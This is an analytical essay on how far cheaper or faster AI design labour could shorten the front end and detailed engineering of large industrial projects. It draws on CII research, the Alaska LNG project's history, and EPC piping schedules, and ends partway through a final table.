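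Engineering design in the narrow sense is the smaller part of this desk work. Preliminary design criteria and diagrams, process and facility planning, and utilities scope together account for only 13 percent of activity-days. The rest of the desk work is largely schedules, plans and scope documents. An AI system that could only design would therefore affect a much smaller part of the front end than one that could also write the plans. The design share may well be larger on a megaproject, where a specialist firm spends many months on FEED, but George's sample can't show this.

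### From activity-days to months

If calculation and drafting took no time, the front end could shorten by more or less than 45 percent. Removing desk work saves no time if a longer task runs alongside it, as with detailed engineering in the five-task schedule. But the saving could exceed 45 percent if the desk work formed one long chain and the other activities mostly ran in parallel.

George's tables of which activities need which documents suggest that much of the desk work has to wait for other activities. To begin the preliminary execution plan, a team compiles 18 inputs. Ten of these, including the funding estimate, the labor plan, the site plan and the contract with the EPC contractor, come from activities outside the calculation and drafting group. The most widely used document is the final list of project objectives, which 15 of the 33 activities need. An AI system could redraft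 the later documents quickly if the objectives changed, but it could not settle the objectives while the owner's executives still disagreed.

On 39 percent of the projects, managers did not agree that the information for the execution plan had been readily available. In a follow-up survey, practitioners said that such plans often lacked vendor data, a complete scope and a clear division of responsibilities. For the utilities and offsite scope, they said that rights of way and the involvement of affected parties were missing. Better drafting would help with an incomplete scope, but the project team has to get vendor data and rights of way from others.

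An activity can also take many days but involve very little work. On the tenth project in the appendix, selecting the contractor took 365 days and 400 of the owner's labor hours, or about one hour a day. Some design activities also involved few hours of work per day. The sixth project spent 100 days and 480 hours on its preliminary design criteria and diagrams, which is less than one person working full time. The fourth project put in 4,840 hours over 80 days, enough for seven or eight people. Faster design labor would probably have shortened the activity on the fourth project. On the sixth, it would have helped if the delay came from engineers being busy with other jobs, but not if they were waiting for answers.

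AI could also save time when work has to be repeated. In many of George's diagrams, a team that fails to get approval has to revise its work and submit it again. If management rejects a funding plan, for example, the team looks for other options and prepares the estimate again. Each round includes some desk work and some waiting for a decision. Cheap design labor would shorten the desk work, and a team that could work out several options in advance might need fewer rounds. George didn't ask how many rounds teams went through, so the survey can't show how much time this would save.

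### Scoring the design itself

In other research, CII scores the result of front-end work and compares the score with how the project turned out. Its older tool, the Project Definition Rating Index, is a checklist scored out of 1,000 points, where lower is better. CII's *Front End Planning* (2006) recommends a score below 200. The version for industrial projects covers 70 elements of project scope and, like IPA's FEL Index, measures more than engineering.

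The Construction Industry Institute's *The Maturity and Accuracy of Front End Engineering Design (FEED)* (2018) describes how a later team scored the engineering alone, which is closer to what cheap design labor would improve. The team used two checklists, each scored from 0 to 100. The maturity checklist measures how complete the design is at the end of FEED, using 46 engineering elements from the older index. The accuracy checklist uses 27 factors to rate the circumstances in which people produced the drawings, rather than checking the drawings for errors.

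Yussef, Gibson and colleagues (2018), in *Front End Engineering Design (FEED) for Large Industrial Projects*, applied the maturity score to 33 completed projects worth $8.83 billion, or about $268 million each. These are much closer in size to megaprojects than George's. Projects with high maturity did 20 percent better on cost growth, measured against the budget the owners approved at the end of FEED. CII reports a 24 percent advantage for projects that scored high on both maturity and accuracy over those that scored low on both. They also did 12 percent better on change orders, which are formal changes to the agreed work.

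The wording suggests that these are percentage points of the approved budget, in which case the 20 percent would be $200 million on a $1 billion plant. But as with schedule deviation in IPA's figures, the difference may reflect a more realistic budget rather than a cheaper plant. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a complete design from the effects of familiar technology or an experienced owner, either of which could lead to both a mature design and a predictable cost.

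Yussef and colleagues also examined schedule changes, but their main reported result is about cost, and CII's summary of the project gives no schedule figure. Across the front-end studies covered in CII's 2013 review, projects with effective front-end planning had schedule differences of 6 to 39 percent and cost differences of 6 to 25 percent. On a 30-month execution phase, 6 percent would be just under two months and 39 percent almost a year. The range is too wide to use as an estimate of the time saved. It also combines studies that measured different practices, and some of the differences may be in how well projects kept to their schedules rather than in how long they took.

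One of those practices, aligning the front-end team around the same goals, has little to do with design. In a 2006 study, CII reported that projects with better-aligned teams did over 16 percent better on schedule and almost 10 percent better on cost. Alignment may be easier on simple projects, so it may not have caused the whole difference. Still, CII's public summaries give a figure for the schedule benefit of alignment but not for that of more complete drawings.

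### The front end's share of cost and time

None of these studies gives the front end's share of a project's total cost or duration. The 2006 team set out to investigate what resources good planning requires, but its summary reports only that an investment is necessary and that the savings exceed it.

George's labor hours allow a rough check on cost. The first ten projects in the appendix reported an average of about 4,700 hours, including outside firms. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $470,000, or 0.8 percent of the sample's average project cost of $58 million. Marton's site projects, which may be the closest comparison in size, spent 8 to 9 percent on definition when they did it well. The ten projects may have been smaller than average, and definition also has costs other than labor, such as surveys and license fees. But a tenfold gap suggests that the managers left out many hours,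 so George's data are a poor basis for estimating front-end cost.

The best available comparison for time is Khurshid's typical refinery project, in which feasibility, concept design and FEED take 28 percent of the time until the owner accepts the plant. Adding tendering raises the share to 43 percent, which is the fairer comparison because George's front end also includes choosing the contractor.

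Tendering takes up about a third of the front end in Khurshid's schedule, but the four activities involving contracts and contractors account for only 9 percent of activity-days in George's survey. Part of the gap may come from the difference between a large refinery and a project costing tens of millions, and Khurshid's schedule is an illustration rather than a measured average. But a gap would also arise if most front-end activities overlap while tendering comes near the end, when little else is going on. A task with a small share of the activity-days can then take up a large share of the calendar, and faster drafting would do little to shorten the months that bidders need to prepare their prices.

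## Alaska LNG: a front end with published budgets and durations

George's survey shows what front-end teams work on, but it covers small projects and includes no front-end durations. Alaska LNG is a megaproject, and its managers reported their spending and progress in public. The State of Alaska joined the project in 2014 with a share of about 25 percent, and state law required the project team to brief legislators three times a year. The briefings cover only the front end, because construction has never begun.

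The project would bring natural gas from the North Slope, Alaska's Arctic coast, to buyers in Asia. A treatment plant at Prudhoe Bay would remove carbon dioxide, an 800-mile pipeline would carry the gas south, and a plant at Nikiski, southwest of Anchorage, would liquefy about 20 million tonnes a year. The state's main partners were the North Slope gas producers ExxonMobil, BP and ConocoPhillips. In 2014, the sponsors expected the project to cost $45 billion to $65 billion. Steve Butt, the ExxonMobil manager who led the project team, later gave mid-range figures of $25 billion for the liquefaction plant and its marine terminals, $15 billion for the treatment plant and $15 billion for the pipeline (Brehmer, 2016, *Focus shifts to reducing costs, risks for Alaska LNG Project*).

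### The planned front end

In February 2014, state officials told senators that pre-FEED would last up to 18 months and cost about $435 million. FEED would take another two to three years and cost roughly $1.8 billion. Together, the two phases would take up to four and a half years and cost about $2.2 billion before FID, in addition to the concept work already done. *Early planning, design, engineering are key to LNG project success* puts this spending at about 5 percent of the total cost, which is right if the project costs $45 billion. At $65 billion, it would be 3.4 percent.

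The consultancy Black & Veatch's *Observations on Heads of Agreement* (2014) gives similar shares, with about 1 percent for pre-FEED, 2 to 3 percent for FEED and the rest for construction. Both estimates are close to Merrow's 3 to 5 percent for megaprojects in general. The legislature's consultant, Nikos Tsafos, first gave a slightly higher figure of 6 percent for LNG projects, which describes a typical large project that includes everything from the gas field to the export terminal.

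These shares cover everything an owner buys before FID, and engineering is only part of that. In January 2015, Butt told legislators that FEED would cost $1 billion to $3 billion, depending partly on how much equipment the owners bought during it, according to the minutes in the Alaska State Legislature's *House Resources Standing Committee* (2015). Deposits on compressors could therefore make the front end expensive even if the design was cheap.

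The shares also use estimated rather than actual construction costs. Consultants told Alaska legislators in 2026 that two-thirds of LNG projects had exceeded their budgets, with overruns averaging 70 percent (KTOO, *Glenfarne releases Alaska LNG cost estimates as skeptical legislators press for details*, 2026). If a $55 billion project overran by that much, a $2.2 billion front end would fall from 4 percent of the cost to 2.4 percent.

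### Thirty million dollars a year, a month, a week and a day

To explain how spending grows, Butt said the project spent $30 million a year in the concept stage and $30 million a month in pre-FEED, and would spend $30 million a week in FEED and $30 million a day in execution.

The table below converts these rates to annual ones. The concept stage's duration comes from Butt, and the pre-FEED and FEED durations come from the state's plan, using the middle of the range for FEED. The execution duration is the time it would take to spend $55 billion, the middle of the cost range, at $30 million a day.

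| Stage | Spending per year | Duration (years) | Cost at this rate | Share of cost | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | $30 million | 2.5 | $75 million | 0.1% | 22% |
| Pre-FEED | $360 million | 1.5 | $540 million | 0.9% | 13% |
| FEED | $1.56 billion | 2.5 | $3.9 billion | 6.6% | 22% |
| Execution | $10.95 billion | 5 | $54.8 billion | 92% | 43% |

The front end would take 57 percent of the time and 8 percent of the money. If the project cost $45 billion, execution would last about four years and the front end would take 61 percent of the time. At $65 billion, the front end would take 52 percent. All three time shares are above the 43 percent in Khurshid's typical refinery project, even with tendering included.

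Butt chose easily remembered round numbers, and the actual spending differed. The concept stage cost $107 million over two and a half years, or $43 million a year. Pre-FEED cost $376 million in its first 18 months, or $21 million a month, according to the Alaska State Legislature's minutes, *House Resources Standing Committee* (2016). The FEED rate is the hardest to reconcile with the plan, because spending $30 million a week would use up the $1.8 billion budget in 14 months. Butt may have meant the peak rate, or a FEED stage that included large equipment orders. Adding the actual cost of the concept stage to the state's budgets for pre-FEED and FEED puts the front end at about 4 percent of the total.

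So the front end takes up more than half of the planned schedule but only 4 to 8 percent of the cost. In early 2015, the owners had about 130 people on the joint project team, supported by hundreds of contractors. Construction was expected to create 9,000 to 12,000 jobs and would also require buying pipe and machinery.

### Work at a desk

The 57 percent is the share of time before FID, when designers were not the only people working. Some of the work was ordinary engineering that a team can do on computers, such as analyzing the composition of the gas and modeling its flow through the whole system. These models matter because the parts of the system affect each other. For example, changing the temperature of the gas leaving one field by about 10 degrees moved hundreds of barrels of liquids a day to a different part of the system. Another model covered 40 years of maintenance, so that the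 treatment and liquefaction plants could shut down equipment at the same time.

Once the first design was mostly complete, the team looked for savings. By June 2016 it had removed about 40,000 tons of equipment from the treatment plant, and 300 fewer miles of pipeline needed special design for moving ground, according to Nelson's *AKLNG technical work bringing cost down*. Capable AI could speed up this work a great deal and might find more savings, since it could try many more layouts.

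However, some of the desk work depended on other people's decisions. In January 2016, the hydraulic model of the pipeline was 98 percent complete. To finish it, the engineers needed the Alaska Gasline Development Corporation (AGDC), the state's pipeline company, to say where Alaskan communities would take gas from the line and how much they would use.

The original design used pipe 42 inches in diameter, but the governor wanted 48 inches so that the line could carry more gas. The larger pipe would need about 1.8 million tons of steel instead of 1.2 million, but fewer compressor stations. Comparing the two sizes involved both desk work and waiting for a factory. It took four to five months of the pipeline team's time and cost about $22 million, and the team kept the 42-inch pipe.

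No American mill made 48-inch pipe of this kind. The team ordered test sections in August 2015. In early January, Butt expected to test them in February, but later that month he told legislators that the pipe would arrive in April. Software could have compared the two sizes in a few days, but the team would still have needed the pipe to find out how it behaved when bent and welded.

### Work outside the office

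The 42-inch pipe had already gone through such tests. The team bought sections from three mills, heated them as a coating plant would, and stretched and compressed them under rules set by the federal pipeline safety agency. It also tested the Nikiski dock design in a ship simulator with Alaskan marine pilots.

Field crews drilled 61 boreholes on land at the plant site and 25 offshore, and installed 20 monitoring wells. Along the route they surveyed streams, mapped wetlands and looked for cultural sites, according to *Export permits in hand, busy summer ahead for AK LNG*. They could do much of this only in summer. They were finishing their third field season by late 2015, according to the Peninsula Clarion's *AK LNG makes technical progress economics still a challenge*. A fourth followed in 2016. Faster design might have shown the crews earlier where to drill, and more crews could have covered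 more ground in one season, but summer-only work that missed one summer would still have had to wait for the next.

The results went into 13 resource reports for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which had to approve the project's construction. The first draft was about 10,000 pages long, and Butt expected the report on soils alone to reach about 2,000. AI could write such reports quickly once it had the data. But FERC wanted two drafts before the final application, and then it had to prepare an environmental impact statement with other agencies. Butt called this work the critical path in both years' briefings, because the owners could not consider an investment decision until they knew whether they would get a permit.

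The owners also had to agree with each other. Besides the 130 people on the project team, they had about 100 working on commercial terms, royalties and taxes. In January 2015, Butt said the technical work was going extremely well but called the commercial and regulatory issues challenging.

The share of the money that paid for desk work is hard to determine. Butt reported about half a million hours of field and office work in 2015, when the project spent $293 million, or nearly $590 for each hour reported. At the $100 an hour assumed for George's projects, labor would account for about a sixth of the spending. But the Peninsula Clarion reported about 1,000 people at work that year, which would mean only 500 hours each. The count probably leaves out many hours in contractors' offices, so labor's share was probably higher.

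### Why the producers stopped

The partners began pre-FEED in June 2014, and the state originally expected it to take at most 18 months. Nelson (2016) reports in *AKLNG technical work progressing* that the initial design was about 85 percent complete after 18 months. The final documents were due in September 2016, after 27 months, which was about 50 percent longer than the state's original maximum. The pipe-size study and the search for savings explain some of the delay, but the partners' own agreement ran until mid-2017, and Butt considered the project on schedule.

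The extra nine months don't seem to be why the project stalled. In June 2016, Butt said the team had cut costs by perhaps 10 to 15 percent while the market had fallen by 50 to 60 percent. ConocoPhillips said it was unlikely to be ready for a FEED decision in 2017. ExxonMobil wanted an agreement on taxes and royalties first, and Petroleum News reports that the state had left this out of the agreements it was pressing the companies to sign. In August, a study by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie ranked the project among the least competitive in the world. The three producers then said they did not want to pay for the next phase, according to Peninsula Clarion's *Alaska LNG Project to move forward, with changes* (2016).

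If pre-FEED had finished on time, the owners would have faced the same decision at the beginning of 2016. A ConocoPhillips executive was already warning about the market that January, so the owners would probably have made the same choice.

Cheaper design might have mattered more than faster design. BP's regional manager said the partners had spent about $600 million and that FEED would cost two to three times as much. The producers were unwilling to risk the money for FEED. If design labor had been nearly free, they would have had less at risk, and one or more of them might have continued. But they would still have had to pay for field work and early equipment orders, and ExxonMobil would still have wanted its tax terms.

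### State control and a new developer

The governor decided that the state should take over and move to FEED as soon as possible. According to AGDC's *Alaska LNG Project Update* (2017), the joint venture ended on December 31, 2016, and the partners' data went to AGDC. AGDC's president said at the time that the financing would depend on customer contracts (Peninsula Clarion, *AGDC lays out timeline for state takeove of Alaska LNG Project*).

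FERC approved the project in 2020. The project's reports to the US Department of Energy have listed no long-term export or supply contracts since at least 2020, according to Alaska News' *Alaska LNG report targets 2028 completion for in-state pipeline* (2026).

AGDC eventually concluded that the project was too big and complex for the state to manage. It offered 75 percent of the project company to any developer who would pay for the remaining front-end engineering and bring the project to FID. AGDC's *Alaska LNG Fact Sheet* estimates the cost of that work at $150 million. Glenfarne, a New York energy infrastructure company, accepted the terms and took over in March 2025. It plans to build the pipeline first, to supply Alaska's utilities, and add the export plant later.

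Glenfarne's chief executive expected the design work to take about six months and lead to FID by the end of 2025, according to ENR's *Developer Glenfarne Buys Most of Alaska LNG Project Estimated at $44B*. Oil & Gas Journal's *Glenfarne moves toward final engineering, cost estimate* (2025) reports that the engineering firm Worley had started on the pipeline by May 27. Worley finished at the end of the year, after about seven months. Glenfarne called the result "sufficient for a final investment decision" in an announcement carried in BIC Magazine's *Glenfarne announces Phase One Alaska LNG milestones*.

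Seven months is much shorter than the two to three years the state had planned for FEED in 2014, but Worley had much less to do. It designed only the pipeline, about a quarter of the original project by cost, and it built on existing work. The route, pipe tests and soil data dated from the producers' time on the project, and Worley's *Delivering energy security with the Alaska LNG project* (2025) describes the task as using and supplementing earlier engineering.

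It is also unclear how complete the result is. Glenfarne has an interest in presenting the project as ready. Must Read Alaska's *Alaska Senate Resources Examines LNG Lessons from Canada Amid Glenfarne Push* reports that an adviser to the legislature placed its progress between concept selection and pre-FEED. That assessment may reflect missing contracts as well as missing engineering.

Before Worley's work, AGDC's *Alaska LNG Phase 1* (2024) estimated the pipeline's cost at $10.8 billion to $14.9 billion, or 16 percent either side of the midpoint. In June 2026, Glenfarne gave a range of $13.2 billion to $16.9 billion, which is 12 percent either side of a midpoint 17 percent higher. The new range is within the usual accuracy for FEED, but not much narrower than the old one. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same equipment. Glenfarne also used suppliers' bids, so the engineering alone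 didn't produce the new figures.

### Finished engineering, no investment decision

By late November 2026, almost 11 months after Worley finished, Glenfarne had still not made its investment decision. Its workforce lead thought spring 2027 was the earliest realistic date, according to Alaska News' *Alaska LNG isn't hiring yet* (2026). The company had told regulators that the first construction work would start in April 2026 but has since moved the start to 2027.

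Glenfarne says it needs a cut in Alaska's property tax to secure financing, according to Argus' *State lawmakers may hold fate of Alaska LNG* (2026). A bill to cut the tax failed on a tied vote in the state House in July. According to Alaska News' *Where Alaska LNG stands after Lutnick's 'federalized' remark* (2026), as of mid-October South Korea was still reviewing a possible investment, Taiwan had not yet negotiated terms, and no one had announced a completed financing deal or final sales contracts.

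Legislators held back partly because they wanted to see cost estimates, which engineering produces. But Worley had finished its work five months before Glenfarne released any figures. KTOO reports that Glenfarne had withheld its estimates because it feared weakening its position with suppliers and customers. If Worley had done all its work in a day, the estimates might have existed by June 2025, but Glenfarne would have had the same reason to keep them private.

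The whole history divides roughly as follows. The breakdown starts in January 2012, two and a half years before the pre-FEED agreement, to match Butt's figure for the length of the concept stage.

| Period | Months | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to June 2014 | 30 | Concept selection |
| July 2014 to December 2016 | 30 | Pre-FEED |
| January 2017 to May 2025 | 101 | Permits, then the search for buyers and a developer |
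| June to December 2025 | 7 | Pipeline engineering and cost estimate |
| January to November 2026 | 11 | Waiting for tax terms, financing and sales contracts |

Engineering was the main activity for 67 of the 179 months, or 37 percent. Of the other 112 months, AGDC spent three to four years getting the FERC permit, and roughly six years went to waiting for a developer, buyers, money or tax terms. This split is approximate because AGDC also did some design work while it was in charge. ENR mentions a 2022 estimate that lowered the projected capital cost by more than $6 billion.

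Design held up the project for much less than 37 percent of the time, because the engineering periods also include four summers of field work, pipe tests and talks between the owners. Eliminating the final seven months would not so far have brought FID forward, since the finished package has been waiting for longer than it took to produce.

Long waits also create more engineering work. When a legislator asked in 2016 how long the project could pause, Butt answered that soil borings stay valid but design, emissions, socioeconomic and cultural heritage data expire. He said restarting would become really difficult after about a year, partly because FERC would turn to other projects. If design were nearly free, updating the drawings at each restart would cost little, though crews might have to repeat some of the surveys.

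### How typical is Alaska LNG?

The 63 percent of time without major engineering work is not an estimate for megaprojects in general, because few face as many obstacles as Alaska LNG. Butt told legislators that no other LNG project had an 800-mile pipeline and that none then operating treated gas with as much carbon dioxide. The state was both an owner and the tax authority, and companies had tried and failed several times to sell North Slope gas. An LNG terminal built quickly to a proven design would spend far less time on both engineering and waiting.

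But samples of completed projects have the opposite bias. They leave out projects that stall before FID, which faster design is least likely to help.

The planned budget and schedule are a better guide to other projects than the years of waiting, because experienced companies and their advisers drew them up before the market fell. The budget agrees with Merrow's range, but the planned front end was probably longer than most because the project was large and Arctic summers are short. Neither the budget nor the schedule shows what happens after FID, when a contractor's designers have to keep ahead of suppliers and construction crews.

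## Detailed engineering inside a contractor's schedule

After the final investment decision (FID), designers produce the specifications that buyers need to order equipment and the drawings that welders need to make pipe. Hervé Baron, who has managed engineering on large turnkey plants, describes this phase in unusual detail in *The Oil & Gas Engineering Guide* (Baron, 2018). A chart from an earlier edition, *EPC Project* (Baron, 2015), shows about 45 activities, including process simulations, purchase orders, 3D modeling and pipe fabrication, on a 16-month timeline.

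### Why piping sets the pace

Project Value Delivery's *How to easily estimate the duration of an Oil & Gas EPC Project* describes a method, credited to Baron, for estimating how long a whole plant will take from its piping alone. Machines and vessels arrive finished and tested, but crews have to assemble the piping from straight lengths, elbows and flanges. According to Project Controls Online's *The critical path of an Oil & Gas Project* (2011), one welder needs a full day to make a single weld on site in a pipe 500 millimeters across. The same weld takes half a day in a workshop, where crews make about two-thirds of the welds.

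The workshop makes good progress only when it has half of the isometric drawings and 75 percent of the piping materials. An isometric drawing shows a single run of pipe with its dimensions and parts. Crews can erect pipe at a good pace once the workshop has done about 30 percent of its work and 60 percent of the equipment is in place, since the pipes connect to that equipment.

The method uses contractors' records of past projects to turn these conditions into dates. For a large plant with a good front-end design, it gives the following schedule.

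| Milestone | Months since previous milestone | Month |
|---|---|---|
| EPC contract starts | – | 0 |
| Half the equipment is on order | 6 | 6 |
| Engineering is 20 percent complete | 2 | 8 |
| Engineering is 80 percent complete, half the isometric drawings are out and pipe fabrication starts | 10 | 18 |
| Pipe erection is 20 percent complete and at full speed | 6 | 24 |
| Pipe erection is 85 percent complete | 11 | 35 |
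| Mechanical completion | 6 | 41 |

The ten months of engineering are based on designers completing 6 percent of their work each month. On smaller jobs they can complete 9 percent a month, and pipe fabrication then starts around month 15. The 11 months of pipe erection are also based on 6 percent a month, but space on the ground for crews and cranes limits that rate, so having the drawings earlier would not raise it.

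If the designers finish the last 20 percent at the same pace, detailed engineering takes about 21 months on a large plant and 17 on a smaller one. It probably takes longer in practice, because the last drawings depend on the slowest suppliers. Contractors often allow only 9 to 12 months on small plants. These durations start at the EPC contract, which owners usually sign around FID.

Two of three real schedules are close to the 41 months, and the other is about a third longer. *Onshore Oil and Gas Design Schedule Management Process Through Time-Impact Simulations Analyses* (Yi, Lee and Ahn, 2019) examined oil and gas projects that a Korean contractor built abroad. Allowing for ordinary uncertainty, two of the projects had an 85 percent chance of finishing within 42 months and the third within 55. Unforeseen events made all three take longer, so 41 months is better treated as a reasonable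 plan than as a typical result.

### From process diagrams to pipe fabrication

The timetable below fits the activities in Baron's chart to these milestones. It also uses a simplified piping schedule from *The execution of a Complex Project…* (Baron, 2013), which allows three months for routing studies, one for listing materials, two for clarifications with bidders, and six for manufacturing and shipping. Counting these 12 months back from month 18 puts the start of routing at month 6. The other dates are approximate.

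| Months | Work | What the next step waits for |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Process simulations, first piping and instrumentation diagrams, first site layout | Design labor, then the owner's review |
| 1–6 | Equipment specifications, bids, orders for half the equipment | Design labor, then suppliers' bids |
| 6–9 | First vendor drawings, hazard review, pipe routing, 30 percent model review | Suppliers' data, reviews and design labor |
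| 9–10 | List of materials for the main piping order | Design labor |
| 10–12 | Clarifications with pipe suppliers, piping order | Suppliers' answers |
| 12–18 | Pipe manufacture and shipping, with the 60 percent model review and isometric drawings in parallel | Materials, design labor and suppliers' data |
| 18–24 | Pipe fabrication and first erection, with the 90 percent model review and last drawings in parallel | Welding, and equipment to connect to |

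The contractor issues the piping and instrumentation diagrams three times. The first issue goes to the owner for review, and the second goes to the other designers to work from. A team then goes through the diagrams in a hazard and operability study, asking what would happen if, for example, a valve stuck or a pump stopped. The third issue, for construction, includes the changes resulting from the study. AI could redraw the diagrams overnight after each review, but people from the owner and the contractor would still have to agree on what to change.

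Equipment specifications start with a process data sheet, which defines what a machine must do. Mechanical engineers add the materials and construction requirements, and the contractor sends the package to suppliers. Moran's *Competitive Pricing of Process Plants* says that contractors usually want three bids for a significant piece of equipment. Bidders frequently leave out items the contractor requested or propose different payment terms. The price gap between two suppliers is often smaller than the cost of the differences in their contract terms, so the contractor has to settle the terms before it can tell which bid is cheaper. Software could find the omissions in minutes, but suppliers would still need time to prepare prices and negotiate.

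The contractor has to order pipe before the design is finished, because pipe takes six months to arrive. The designers therefore count the materials three times. They use the first count to ask for prices, the second to place the main order, and the third, much later, to order whatever is short.

Meanwhile, the designers build a 3D model of the plant and review the model with the owner when it is roughly 30, 60 and 90 percent complete. The table is based on another chart from the handbook, *3D Model centered Engineering Development* (Baron, 2015).

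| Model review | Process diagrams used | Equipment information used | Pipes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First issue | The contractor's own drawings | Main lines |
| Second | Issued for design | First vendor drawings | Lines at least 4 inches in diameter |
| Third | Issued for construction | Approved vendor drawings | All lines |

After the first review, the designers can settle the site layout and count enough of the pipe to place the main order. They can finish the last isometric drawings and the final count only after the third review. Civil drawings also come out in stages. The first show the foundations, later ones add the main underground pipes and cable trenches, and the last show small branches, pipe supports and paving.

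Between the first and third reviews of the model, the designers replace their guesses about the equipment with the manufacturers' drawings. The manufacturers can't start those drawings until they have orders, so how fast the model advances depends only partly on drafting speed.

### The vendor-data loop

When a plant needs a compressor, for example, the process engineers specify the gas, the flow and the pressures, and the contractor orders a machine that meets the specification. The maker then designs the machine and sends back its weight, the positions of its anchor bolts and pipe connections, the maximum force that pipes may exert on those connections, its power demand and its control signals.

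The plant's civil engineers can finish the foundation only then. The piping engineers calculate how hard the hot, pressurized pipes will push on the machine. If the force exceeds the maker's limit, they have to reroute the pipes or persuade the maker to accept more. The electrical engineers size the cables and switchgear for the actual motor. The contractor also checks the maker's drawings and returns comments, so a drawing may go back and forth more than once before the maker certifies it.

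A diagram in Baron's slides shows the vendor at the center, connected to the process, layout, piping, civil, electrical and instrument designers. A change in one machine can therefore create work for six groups.

While they wait for a machine's certified data, designers can borrow dimensions from a similar machine on an earlier project and correct the drawings later. They risk having to redo a lot of work, but nearly free design labor would remove most of that cost. A contractor could then design the whole plant around assumed machines and update every drawing on the day the certified data arrived. It would still be unwise to pour a foundation from assumed data, because anchor bolts are much harder to move once the concrete has hardened.

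The need for data also affects when contractors buy equipment. According to Project Controls Online's *Is your Project schedule under control?*, planners set delivery dates partly by when the site needs the equipment and partly by when the designers need the vendor's drawings. Contractors may have to order a pump early, even if crews could install it late, so that the maker will start drawing it. Yi and colleagues recommend making the delivery of major drawings a condition of payment, which gives the maker a reason to send them on time.

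Part of this wait is design work at another company. If AI became available to everyone, the compressor maker's engineers would work faster too. But the maker would still need information from its own suppliers, such as a motor's dimensions, and its engineers might still work through orders in turn.

The loop also gives a rough date for the first concrete under major equipment, which the piping method doesn't include. Concrete work can begin around month 11 if the contractor has ordered half the equipment by month 6, the makers take three months to send usable drawings, and the civil engineers take two more to design the foundations. Foundations for pipe racks and buildings may start earlier, since the contractor can calculate most of their loads. The first pipes go up between months 18 and 24, probably around month 20 or 21.

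With these dates, detailed engineering overlaps with site work for about ten months and with purchasing for nearly its whole length. The Construction Industry Institute's *Model Planning and Controlling System for EPC of Industrial Projects* (1987) says it is impossible to engineer and build an industrial facility without some overlap, partly because vendors engineer some of the equipment themselves.

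### How much a design delay matters

Yi and colleagues also tested how delays would affect their three projects. They simulated each schedule many times with varying task durations. Then they delayed the two most influential activities in each of engineering, procurement and construction, and measured how much later the project finished. These are the results for a 60-day delay.

| Project | Planned duration (months) | Delay in engineering | Delay in procurement | Delay in construction |
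|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 54.5 days | 7.3 days | 7.3 days |
| 2 | 42 | 28 days | 12 days | 12 days |
| 3 | 42 | 42.5 days | 24 days | 24 days |

They conclude that engineering is up to ten times as influential as the other phases. That ratio comes from Project 1, where a 30-day delay moved the finish by 17.5 days when applied to engineering and by 1.8 days when applied to either of the other phases. In the 60-day test, the ratios for the three projects are about 7, 2 and 2. The results for procurement and construction are also identical in all three projects, which would be unlikely if the delays really affected different activities. The contractor's schedules had very little float, so a late drawing was more likely to delay the finish than on a looser schedule.

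The simulation is still good evidence that late design can delay a plant by weeks. Finishing design early might not bring the plant's completion forward by as much, because another chain of tasks may then become the longest, as the compressor's did in the five-task schedule.

On Project 2, the critical activities included fabricating the main compressor and building and transporting the first module, so faster plant design would have had little effect on them. On Project 1, the critical activities included the process design basis and the piping arrangement drawings, so faster design might have helped considerably.

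Piping made up the largest share of the activities on the critical paths, 28 percent on average, followed by process work at 18 percent and civil work at 17. These are shares of the number of activities, not of their duration. They also seem to combine design with fabrication and construction, so the 28 percent does not measure how long the projects waited for piping designers.

### Engineering's share of cost and hours

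The cost of design work depends heavily on how much of the plant is custom-designed. The Construction Industry Institute's *A Framework and Practices for Cost-Effective* (1998) puts typical engineering costs at 5 to 10 percent of total installed cost for projects that consist mainly of standard equipment, and 15 to 20 percent for custom-designed process plants. On a $5 billion plant, engineering would therefore cost $250 million to $500 million with mainly standard equipment, or $750 million to $1 billion with a custom design.

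The researchers studied whether owners could get engineering down to 2 percent. They concluded that this was possible with standard equipment, but that only some reduction was realistic with custom process designs. So even before modern AI, companies could avoid most design labor by buying equipment that someone had already designed.

These figures are almost three decades old, but later ones are similar. Poddar's 2008 range of 10 to 20 percent covers most of the same range. *Cost estimate of Oil & gas facilities* (Baron, 2013) gives 15 percent as typical. Baron's slides from the same year date two-dimensional drafting to about 15 years earlier, when the Institute published its figures. If the share hasn't changed since then, 3D modeling did not make engineering much cheaper relative to the rest of the plant. But Baron's 15 percent also includes project management and site supervision, so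 the figures are too different to be sure.

If AI made design labor free, an owner would not save the whole 15 percent, because someone would still have to manage the contracts and supervise the crews.

Contractors can estimate the hours these services take from the number of pieces of equipment. Baron's typical figures are 1,800 hours per item for a refinery, 2,500 for a gas plant and 4,000 for a gas liquefaction plant. A liquefaction plant with 500 items would need 2 million hours, or about 570 people working full time for 21 months. At $100 an hour, they would cost $200 million, or 15 percent of the cost of a $1.3 billion plant.

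Public data on how engineering hours are divided between disciplines are poor. Projectmaterials' *Piping Careers in EPC Projects*, a trade blog post, puts piping at 30 to 40 percent of the hours, more than process, structural, electrical and instrument design combined. It doesn't describe the projects behind the figure. A large share is believable, though, because the same post estimates that a mid-size refinery project needs 15,000 to 25,000 piping isometric drawings.

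That would make piping the obvious place to start cutting engineering hours, but it may not be the best place to cut months from the schedule. The isometric drawings come late and in huge numbers, whereas the order dates for the machines that take longest to deliver depend on a few dozen early specifications.

### The same schedule with almost no design time

Suppose AI cut the time for all of the contractor's drafting and calculation in the 41-month schedule to almost nothing. Designers would still have to wait for other firms and for reviews, and crews would still need 23 months from the start of pipe fabrication to mechanical completion. The time saved overall would depend on how early fabrication could start and whether the equipment would be ready.

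The piping materials come first. If the owner reviews the process diagrams in one month and the contractor then counts the materials immediately, they reach the site in month 9, after Baron's two months for clarifications and six for manufacturing and shipping. The designers can order them without vendor data because they count the pipe from the first model, which uses their own equipment drawings.

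The isometric drawings need vendor data. The contractor takes six months to order half the equipment. If bids, negotiations and approvals take three of those months and desk work takes the other three, then without the desk work the orders would go out in month 3. The vendors would send their drawings three months later, and the remaining model reviews would take two more months, so the isometric drawings would be ready in month 8.

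Pipe fabrication can therefore start in month 9 instead of month 18, and the critical path now runs through the pipe mills. If nothing else interfered, the plant would be complete in month 32, nine months early.

But pipe erection would then need to reach full speed in month 15, with 60 percent of the equipment already standing. Suppliers and crews would have 12 months to get from the equipment orders to that point, instead of the 18 in the original schedule. The table shows how the outcome depends on the time they need. For simplicity, it treats the equipment on order and the equipment that has to be standing as the same group.

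| Months from equipment order to erection | Original completion (month) | Completion with almost no design time (month) | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
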